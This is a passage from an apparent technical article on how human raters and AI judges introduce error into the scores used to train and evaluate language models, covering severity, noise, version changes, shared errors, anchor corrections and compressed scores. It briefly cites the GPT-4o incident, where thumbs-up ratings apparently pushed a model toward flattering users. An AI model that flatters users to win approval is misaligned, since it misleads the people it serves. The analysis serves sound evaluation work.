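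Before using the model, people given a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those given an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of what people produced depended on the real model, and the description had no effect on it. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how much their impressions changed (regression coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two measures), but the quality of what they produced didn't (−0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant).

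That last link is partly to be expected, because both measures are the same person's opinions of the same session. The quality scores are GPT-5's estimates, which the researchers checked against human raters on a subset of the work. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards. This goes further than their experiment, in which people gave one named model an overall rating and didn't choose between unlabelled answers.

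The study gives a strong reason to hide model names from raters. If everyone knows an answer comes from the new version, their shared expectation raises every score for that version. In the measurement model, this effect looks the same as higher quality, and hiring more raters who know the name won't remove it. Thumbs-up ratings, which played a part in the GPT-4o incident, come from users who always know which product they are rating.

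In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had volunteers teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards as it worked. The volunteers sent more positive rewards than negative ones, even early in training, so the robot's progress can't fully explain the imbalance. Some also rewarded objects that the robot hadn't used yet, as a hint about what to do next.

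A constant positive bias cancels out when training compares several answers to one prompt, but it can seriously harm training when the agent decides how long a task lasts. Suppose the teacher's rewards average +0.5 per step and training maximizes their total. Training would then favor a robot that lingers in the kitchen for 40 steps and collects 20 over one that finishes the cake in 10 steps and collects 5.

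The second habit is to judge behavior against what the agent usually does. James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to give feedback to a virtual dog. The same mediocre performance drew more positive feedback if the dog had been doing worse before, and more negative feedback if it had been doing better. The researchers concluded that such feedback resembles an advantage:

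$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from the agent's usual behavior there. The COACH algorithm uses human feedback in place of the advantage when it updates the policy.

If people who grade chatbots become stricter over time, an answer that earned a 7 in the first week of training might earn a 5 in the sixth, and average scores could stay flat while the chatbot improves. A developer can test for this by having raters regrade old answers mixed in with new ones.

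### The conditions raters work in

Some of the error in human scores comes from the rating job itself. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and an unnamed person who works with the prompts, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, which relays the same investigation, reports that contractors rate four replies on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

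Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports the unnamed worker's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* describes them as only sometimes hard to reconcile. This is one person's account, but changing guidelines can make scores from different months impossible to compare directly, even if every rater follows the rules perfectly. For example, if a new guideline penalizes emojis, a reply that deserved a 6 in August may deserve a 4 in September. Storing the version of the guidelines with each score, and having raters rescore a few old replies after every change, would show the size of the shift.

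Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. Two of three anonymous contractors said this had happened, and one of the three admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, confirmed on the record that it bans the practice and removes people it catches. One contractor said colleagues use AI "all the time", but that is an impression, and how common the practice is remains unknown.

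A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that the contractor doubted this mattered much, since hundreds of others were rating too. For random choices, the contractor is roughly right if many people rate each output. Suppose two replies deserve 6 and 3 on the seven-point scale, and a fifth of the raters answer at random, averaging 4. The replies then average 5.6 and 3.2, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, but the better reply still scores higher. If only one person rated each reply, though, a fifth of the training data would be meaningless.

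Hidden repeats and a shared set of outputs catch some of these raters more easily than others:

| Rater | Consistency on repeats | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common tastes | High | High |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | High | Low |
| Answers at random | Low | Low |
| Always picks the worst | High | Negative |
| Copies an AI model's scores | Usually high | Often high, especially with others who copy |

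Raters who copy the same AI model can look like the best on the panel because they agree with each other, and a developer who rewards agreement may promote them. Catching them requires evidence other than agreement. OpenAI's contractors watch for repetitive wording and very fast work. According to one internal document, they should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and must not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable.

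Raters may also have to judge things they don't understand. In December 2024, Google reportedly told contractors who evaluated its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. The notes are useful only if they stay attached to the scores, because otherwise a 6 for tidy formatting looks the same as a 6 for sound medical advice.

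### When disagreement is information

Statistics may not distinguish a careful rater with unusual tastes from a careful rater who has noticed a problem the others missed. Suppose an answer about the wine stain recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. Four raters find it clear and practical and give it 8. The fifth knows that the mixture produces toxic gas and gives it 1. The average is 6.6 and the median is 8, both far too high because the majority missed the danger.

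Other disagreements can't be resolved this way. For example, a user asks whether a business plan is any good, and the policy replies with a blunt list of its flaws. Five raters value candour and give the reply a 9, while five others find it needlessly discouraging and give it a 3. All ten understood the reply, and each would give it the same score again. A blander reply gets a 6 from everyone, so the two replies have the same average score.

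Both replies average 6, so training favours neither, although each of the ten raters either values or dislikes candour and thinks one reply is better than the other. If six of the ten had valued candour, the blunt reply would have averaged 6.6, and training would have pushed the policy towards bluntness for every user. The result therefore depends on which raters the developer hired.

When raters err independently around the right answer, their average gets closer to it as the panel grows. The average of a divided panel also stabilizes as the panel grows, but at a compromise that may match nobody's view.

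To tell the cases apart, a developer can have raters score independently, explain their scores, and then read one another's explanations. The four raters in the first example would presumably lower their scores after learning about the gas. The two camps in the second would probably keep their scores and divide the same way on other blunt replies. Neither result is conclusive, because some people give in to a majority and groups can share a misconception.

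Raters can also disagree because they weight qualities differently. When asked for one overall score, one expert may emphasize technique and another mood, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues split the judgements into five dimensions. Separate scores show where the experts disagree, but the experts were rarely unanimous, which suggests that plenty of disagreement remained within the dimensions.

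A plain average gives more weight to raters who use more of the scale. Suppose one rater gives two replies 5 and 1, while another gives them 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 2.5, so the first rater's preference wins. Among experts whose use of extreme scores ranges from 10% to 81%, this could decide many close cases. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same spread evens out their influence, but it also reduces the influence of the rater who gave a 1 because of the toxic gas. A developer who keeps each rater's scores can average them with and without rescaling and look at the outputs where the results differ.

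## Checking an AI judge for severity, noise and version changes

Having every judge score every answer costs far less with AI judges than with people. Hidden repeats are also simpler, because each call to a model starts without any memory of the earlier score.

Sunkavalli built such a grid for 2,377 student essays in an August 2026 audit. Twelve judges, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters marked every essay. Each judge scored each essay at least three times. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

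Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the scores, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. But the audit is a single-author preprint without peer review, and all the judges ran on one company's platform. Judges may also treat school essays differently from chatbot answers.

### Similar correlations, very different severity

Six of the twelve judges show the pattern on the ENEM essays:

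| Judge | Average distance from the human scores | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, yet all twelve correlations fell between .47 and .56. A developer choosing by correlation would pick Opus 4.6, which scored the average essay 147 points below the human mark.

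The two trained ASAP raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scoring range, while the eleven AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for that, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the raters.

The human ENEM scores come from practice websites that don't record who marked which essay, so the zero point in the table is uncertain, though this doesn't affect the 219-point spread. Severity also varies with the wording of the rubric, at least in English. Sunkavalli compared the judges' order of severity under two wordings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was .89 for the Portuguese rubric and .56 for the English one. A measured offset therefore applies to a judge only when it is used with the same prompt.

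The audit found no clear evidence that correcting for severity affects the choice of judge, which is one of its two null results. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with the human scores, corrected each judge's severity, and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but random corrections could produce larger swaps than any of these. The test could detect only large swaps, so correcting for severity might still change which of two closely matched judges ranks higher.

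### Ten calls or ten judges

Suppose a developer picks one of these judges at random and has it score one essay. The audit's variance components show how much each kind of disagreement between judges adds to the error. They are in squared points on the 1,000-point scale:

| Source of error | One call | Ten calls to one judge | Ten judges, one call each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (overall severity) | 4,048 | 4,048 | 404.8 |
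| Judge by prompt (severity on one essay topic) | 245 | 245 | 24.5 |
| Judge by essay (taste) | 3,471 | 3,471 | 347.1 |
| Repetition (noise) | 1,877 | 187.7 | 187.7 |
| Total | 9,641 | 7,951.7 | 964.1 |

As with human raters, repeated scoring by one judge reduces only the noise, so even a thousand calls couldn't bring the total below 7,764. Calling ten judges once each reduces every component. The typical error, which is the square root of the total, is 98 points for one call, 89 for ten calls to one judge, and 31 for ten judges.

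Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found the same weakness in repeated calls when judges had to pick the better of two answers. On a deliberately tricky benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, was right 46.3% of the time with one call and 48.2% with a majority vote over five. Errors were correlated across repeated calls, at 0.94 or higher for the Qwen judges and about 0.7 for judges from the company MiniMax.

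Repeated calls help more in group-relative training, because the judge's severity, both overall and on the prompt, cancels out when one judge scores the whole group. The remaining variance is 3,471 + 1,877 = 5,348 for one call and about 3,659 for ten, a cut of 32% instead of 18%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can also remove some of the noise without extra calls. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7 and estimates that this caused between 38% and 100% of the repetition variance, depending on the judge.

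### Judges share their mistakes

The figure of 964 for ten judges holds only if the judges' errors are independent and their grades centre on the right standard, and neither is true here.

The twelve judges' offsets average −88 points, so a panel drawn from them would give scores centred about 88 points below the human scores. Those scores would be steady, staying within about 31 points of that centre.

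Judges may also make the same mistake about the same essay. Variance components don't capture these shared errors, because they measure how the judges differ from one another. If every judge gives a confused essay 100 points too many, the extra points look like a real difference in quality. The components and the 88-point offset together predict a typical error of about 127 points for a judge's average over three calls, but the actual distance from the human scores was about 191. Errors in the human scores explain part of the excess, and errors that the judges share presumably explain much of the rest.

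Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested for shared mistakes by comparing three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. In 84 judgements, Jev was confident but differed from the human label. The three judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

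Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 72 confident errors on material that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the human raters disagreed. The judges may share a defensible reading that a narrow majority of raters rejected. Whether or not that reading is defensible, adding judges who share it won't correct it, which is a problem for a developer who wants the panel to reproduce the human standard.

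A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, into a number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to judges that made categorical choices. *SynthAVE* used AI judges to check product data for online shops.

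| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models come from different companies and were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors overlapped the most. Using judges from several providers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

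In the essay example, the 9,641 covers only the error that judges don't share, so a more realistic estimate must add the shared part. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, the unshared part would be 79% of the total, and the shared part would be 9,641 × 0.21/0.79, or about 2,560. Averaging ten judges would reduce only the unshared part, to about 964, leaving a total error variance of about 3,520. This is still far better than ten calls to one judge, but more than three times the figure for independent judges. The correlation comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration.

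The studies disagree about whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's nine judges labelled how pairs of sentences relate, and their majority vote matched the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%). Rao and Callison-Burch also found no panel that was reliably better than the best judge. But the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members. A developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad one. With labels, it makes sense to find the best judge first and add others only if they make different errors.

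Shared errors also make agreement look more convincing than it is. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them. Hossain's team shows that when ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations can make a small difference between two systems look statistically significant. In one category of questions, 28% of the simulated comparisons were significant when each vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once.

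### Are AI judges lenient or severe?

On the ENEM essays, eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human standard, and on ASAP all eleven did. This might suggest that AI judges are harsh in general, but Rao and Callison-Burch found a more mixed picture across nine sets of material. Five of them show the range:

| Material and measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
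| Essays by English learners, five levels | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| Assistant replies, five levels | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics, three levels | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| Chemistry answers, percentage of criteria met | +2.2 | −6.8 | +3.9 |
| Health advice, percentage of criteria met | −13.8 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

Each number is the judge's average minus the human average. The judges were usually severe on graded scales, but not on replies about set topics. On yes/no criteria, whether the grades were severe or lenient depended on the judge. Luna was slightly lenient on chemistry and severe on health advice, while Gemini was severe on chemistry and almost neutral on health.

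Changing the rubric can change a judge's severity even when the essays stay the same. Sunkavalli had eleven judges give the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. The change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

The human reference scores matter as much. Two raters marked each learner essay, and almost half of their averages fell halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. Compared with the rounded-up scores, the second model of Jev's type scored 0.46 levels too low. Rounding the halves down instead removed this offset. It also shrank the offsets of the three judges in the table, but they stayed negative.

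AI judges have often scored below human raters on graded scales, especially for essays, but whether they are harsher or more lenient depends on the task, the rubric and the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good a learner's essay must be for top marks. They formed this explanation after seeing the errors and haven't tested it.

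### When a new version replaces the judge

Providers update their models, and an update can move the scores as much as a change of judge. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit shifted severity on the same ENEM essays:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
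| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so one update's effect doesn't predict the next. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project would see average scores fall by 133 points with no change in the essays. Because the judges ran on a hosted platform, changes to the serving software could also have contributed to these shifts.

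The second null result concerns "silent drift", Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement with the human scores stayed the same. In four of the five changes, agreement moved as well. Monitoring agreement can therefore catch an update, but it doesn't show how far or in which direction the scores moved.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out changes in serving by using open-weight models, whose files they could freeze. They had the old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, and found three kinds of change:

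- **Origin.** Qwen 3.6 scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, and the shift was fairly even across weak and strong proposals.
- **Order.** Gemma 4 was much harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (0.80 standard deviations) but more lenient on strong ones (0.43). The average moved by only 0.11, which hides most of the change.
- **Resolution.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread.

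The new versions also changed which proposals ranked highest, replacing between 37% and 59% of the top 30%. Running the same version twice changes some of these proposals too. Beyond that baseline, the new versions replaced 12% of the top group for Qwen, 35% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on a set of anchors before using it. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If the old and new versions' rankings of the anchors differ more from each other than either version's rankings differ between two runs, the developer should rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one. If only the average score has changed, a correction may be enough.

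The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data. The categories also overlap. On the full set of proposals, even Qwen's rankings changed more than repeated runs would explain. Still, the order of the checks makes sense, because no correction can recover differences that no longer appear in the new judge's scores.

A newer version may not be more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases as judges on three sets of answer pairs. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement.

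### Correcting a judge with anchors

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with trusted scores. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average offset on this set from every score the judge gives. If the trusted scores average 5.2 and the judge's average 6.4, the developer subtracts 1.2 from each of the judge's scores. A linear correction, $\hat{s} = a + bs$, also stretches or shrinks the scale. Here $s$ is the judge's score, and the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors.

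Sunkavalli tested both on ENEM essays that had played no part in fitting them. This test wasn't among the pre-registered ones.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |

Ten anchors gave most of the benefit. The advantage of the linear correction was too small to be certain. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse (178 points) because it overfitted the anchors.

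The error that remains after correcting Nova Lite's offset is still large enough to affect many pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before the correction. The correction reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

A correction also can't be carried over to other material. Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to Gemini's scores for how engaging a reply was. This raised the share of scores that matched the human label from 23% to 80% in one set of conversations, but lowered it from 63% to 41% in another. Even within one kind of material, the right correction may differ between weak and strong outputs, as it did for some of the essays in Sunkavalli's audit.

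If $b$ is positive, neither correction improves a single judge's ranking of outputs. In group-relative training, the offset cancels out, and a linear correction only multiplies every advantage by $b$, a factor that standard GRPO removes when it divides by the spread of the group's scores. Anchors are therefore most useful as corrections when developers mix scores from different judges or versions, use a threshold to choose which outputs to keep, or report average scores over time.

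### A routine for developers

These results suggest a routine for any judge whose scores will be used in training:

1. Collect 30 to 100 outputs of the kind the judge will score, from poor to excellent, and have several trained raters score them. Keep some aside for testing corrections.
2. Have the judge score each anchor several times with the exact prompt and settings planned for training. Record its offset, its noise, how well it ranks the anchors, and how many different scores it uses.
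3. Correct the offset if the scores will be mixed or compared with a threshold. Use a linear correction only if it does better on the anchors kept aside.
4. Pin the judge to a dated version where the provider offers one, or use an open-weight model. Store the version, prompt and settings with every score.
5. Rescore the anchors on a schedule and before any change of version. If the scores have moved, check resolution and order before correcting the average.

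The more anchors the scheduled check uses, the smaller the shift it can detect. Suppose the changes in individual scores after an update have a standard deviation of 50 points. With 20 anchors, the standard error of the average change is $50/\sqrt{20}$, or about 11 points, so a shift of 133 points would be obvious, but one of 19 could easily be noise. With 100 anchors, the standard error is 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the 19-point shift from noise. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100.

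Pinning a judge's version can fail if the provider withdraws the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, so only eleven judges scored the English essays. A training run that depends on a hosted judge needs a tested replacement. Finishing the run with one version is also safer, because a new version may rank answers differently and so change which ones training reinforces.

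### Statistical models of the judge

Averages and variances treat the distance between a 3 and a 4 as equal to the distance between a 4 and a 5. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, drop that assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one in which the probability that an output of quality $\theta$ gets a score of at least $k$ is

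$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\big)$$

The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring $k or higher, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and an output has a quality of 1. If the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the output has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. With a stricter threshold of 1.5, the chance is 27%.

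Choi's team fitted the model to each judge's scores under four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They accept a judge if such small changes make little difference and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality is real variation rather than uncertainty. GPT-4o passed both tests when it scored the relevance of summaries. When it scored how engaging dialogues were, it passed the 70% test but was far too sensitive to changes in the prompt. These tests need no human scores, so they check a judge's reliability but not its validity.

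The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* describes a Bayesian alternative. It models each score as depending on properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or an AI, and properties of the output, such as its length or which model wrote it. A developer can then estimate, with an uncertainty range, whether an AI judge favours long answers more than human raters do. With only a few dozen anchors, that range may be too wide to tell a biased judge from a fair one.

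## Detecting and undoing compressed scores

Subtracting an offset removes most of a judge's severity. Compressed scores are harder to repair, because the judge often gives good and bad outputs exactly the same score.

Scores can bunch at the top of the scale or in the middle, for different reasons. Bunching at the top is common when a judge reads one answer by itself, because a fluent answer tends to look good without a better one to compare it with. Some models are also overconfident. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges gave scores concentrated near 10.

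Scores are more likely to bunch in the middle when a judge has little evidence or doesn't know how good an output must be to earn a 4. The midpoint is then the safe choice, because on a five-point scale a 3 can be off by at most two points, while a 5 can be off by four.

### Three checks

All three checks need a set of outputs that ranges from poor to excellent, such as an anchor set. If every answer is good, the scores should be close together.

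The simplest check is a histogram, which shows where the scores bunch and which numbers the judge never uses.

The second is the share of ties, meaning pairs of answers that get the same score. A judge that used all ten numbers equally often would tie on about 10% of random pairs. A judge that gave 45% of answers a 7, 45% an 8 and 10% a 9 would tie on about 42%.

The third is the slope of the judge's scores on the reference scores. A developer fits the line

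$$\text{judge} = a + b \times \text{reference}$$

and looks at $b$. If answers worth 3, 6 and 9 get 7, 8 and 9, then $b$ is 1/3, so each extra point of quality earns a third of a point. A slope near 1 means the judge spreads the scores as widely as the reference does. Slope and ties measure different things: scores of 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 for the same three answers would have a tiny slope but no ties.

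### Ties between preferred and rejected answers

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often ties occur. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, a training dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve judges scored each answer by itself, ten times, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Three of the judges were models trained specifically for grading.

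The scores were unstable. Even the steadiest judges gave their own most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40% to 50% of the time. The scores were also high. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but under some judges the rejected answers averaged between 7 and 8. That alone doesn't prove compression, because a rejected answer may be good and merely worse than its rival. The ties are stronger evidence. The table divides the pairs by which answer scored higher, in percent, with GPT-4's preference as the standard:

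| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the answer GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as correct. A developer who saw only the second figure would think the judge was excellent.

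A longer scale reduced ties but didn't always add information. InternLM's share of ties halved, but the new verdicts were right only about half the time. If ties were broken at random, InternLM's accuracy would be 51% on either scale, while Llama's would rise from 71% to 75% on the longer one. Fewer ties therefore indicate better grading only if accuracy also rises.

### Getting finer scores from the same judge

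Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The written score keeps only one of these possibilities. Girrbach's team tried three ways to recover what the written score leaves out.

**Probability-weighted scores.** The developer asks the judge to write only a number, reads the probability $p(i)$ of each score $i$, and takes the weighted average:

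$$S = \frac{\sum_i i \, p(i)}{\sum_i p(i)}$$

Suppose two answers would both get an 8, since 8 is the likeliest score for each:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.7 |

The weighted scores break the tie because the judge leaned towards 9 for answer A and 7 for answer B. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities matters when the judge might write something other than a number. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which uses such scores to steer recommendations, also checks that the numbers on the scale account for more than 90% of the total probability. If they don't, the judge probably hasn't understood the request.

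The developer can ask the judge whether an answer is good and use the probability that the judge replies "yes" as the score.

**Probes.** A model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Girrbach and colleagues took the activations at the point where the judge was about to write its score, and trained the weights to separate better answers from worse ones. Some of the training pairs came from Tülu. Others paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, which requires no labeling.

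They compared the methods on ten sets of answer pairs, with ties between written scores settled at random. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, for probes trained on Tülu:

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
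| Prometheus | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

Weighted scores improved three of the five judges by four to six points. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that weighted scores usually did better than the single most likely score. The gain was in ordering answers, but when Girrbach's team compared scores with ratings from people or GPT-4, weighted scores correlated with those ratings about as well as written scores did (0.64 against 0.63 for Selene-1).

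The method failed completely with Prometheus, which didn't follow the instruction to write only a number. It lowered accuracy with Qwen3 14B, and in another test, in which the judges ranked answers from 22 models, its weighted scores had a slight negative correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking (−0.15). One possible cause is that Qwen models write numbers digit by digit, so a 10 begins with the token "1". If a judge gives a 60% chance to 10 and 40% to 9, the score should be 9.6, but a program that counts the "1" as a score of 1 would calculate 4.2. A scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 9 avoids this problem.

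The probability of "yes" was less dependable than weighted scores. It improved two judges but made Selene-1 four points worse, and for all five judges it correlated less with ratings than written scores did. The researchers attribute this to most of the probabilities being close to 0 or 1. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found the same pattern when three small models judged solutions to mathematics problems, with between 68% and 96% of the probabilities near 0 or 1. These probabilities weren't exactly tied, so they could still rank answers. A developer can spread them out by converting each probability $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which turns 0.998 and 0.990 into 6.2 and 4.6.

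Probes worked for the two judges whose weighted scores had failed, but their results varied considerably from one training run to the next. On one of the ten datasets, UltraFeedback, all three probes did worse than written scores, and the probes for Phi-4 and Qwen3 also matched individual ratings less well. On JudgeBench, the probe for Qwen3 14B picked the correct answer in 90% of pairs, compared with 61% for the model's written scores. A gain this large deserves some suspicion, because a probe can learn any feature that separates its training pairs, and that feature may not be quality.

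Gulati and Wunder tested how well probes carry over to new material. They considered a developer who wants to find as many errors as possible but can check only 5% of a model's solutions. Choosing solutions with a probe caught more errors than choosing them by the probability of "yes" in all six tests, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. But a probe trained on one set of problems was less accurate on a second set than a probe trained on that second set. The two sets also differed in technical settings, so the change of problems may not fully explain the gap in accuracy. A developer who uses a probe as a judge should check it again whenever the kind of task changes.

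Some providers don't give access to a model's internals, which probes need, or to its token probabilities, which the other two methods need. With a closed model, a developer can approximate the weighted score by sampling the written score several times and averaging. In the example above, averaging ten sampled scores for each answer would put A ahead of B about 96% of the time.

### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

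In those tests the scores bunched near the top. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that scores bunched in the middle when GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The prompt contained only the person's name, the company and a five-point scale. The model gave 60.6% of them the midpoint, "meets expectations", and only 0.4% anything lower. Managers who rate their staff produce a similar pattern.

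The researchers then defined each point as a fifth of the group, so that 1 meant the worst 20% of these executives. The model still gave only 0.2% of them a 1. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores more widely but raised the share given a 1 only to 0.8%. It also raised the average, so the extra spread came mainly from more high scores.

The same remedy worked much better on job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without knowing the levels. When it rated five at once on the scale of fifths, it gave each score to about 20% of the applications, and its average error fell from 0.68 levels to 0.53. Real applications may be harder to tell apart than these, which were written to differ in quality. Still, the contrast suggests that part of the problem with the executives was a lack of evidence. It is hard to judge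 how well someone did a job from a name and a company, but the text of an application contains what the judge needs.

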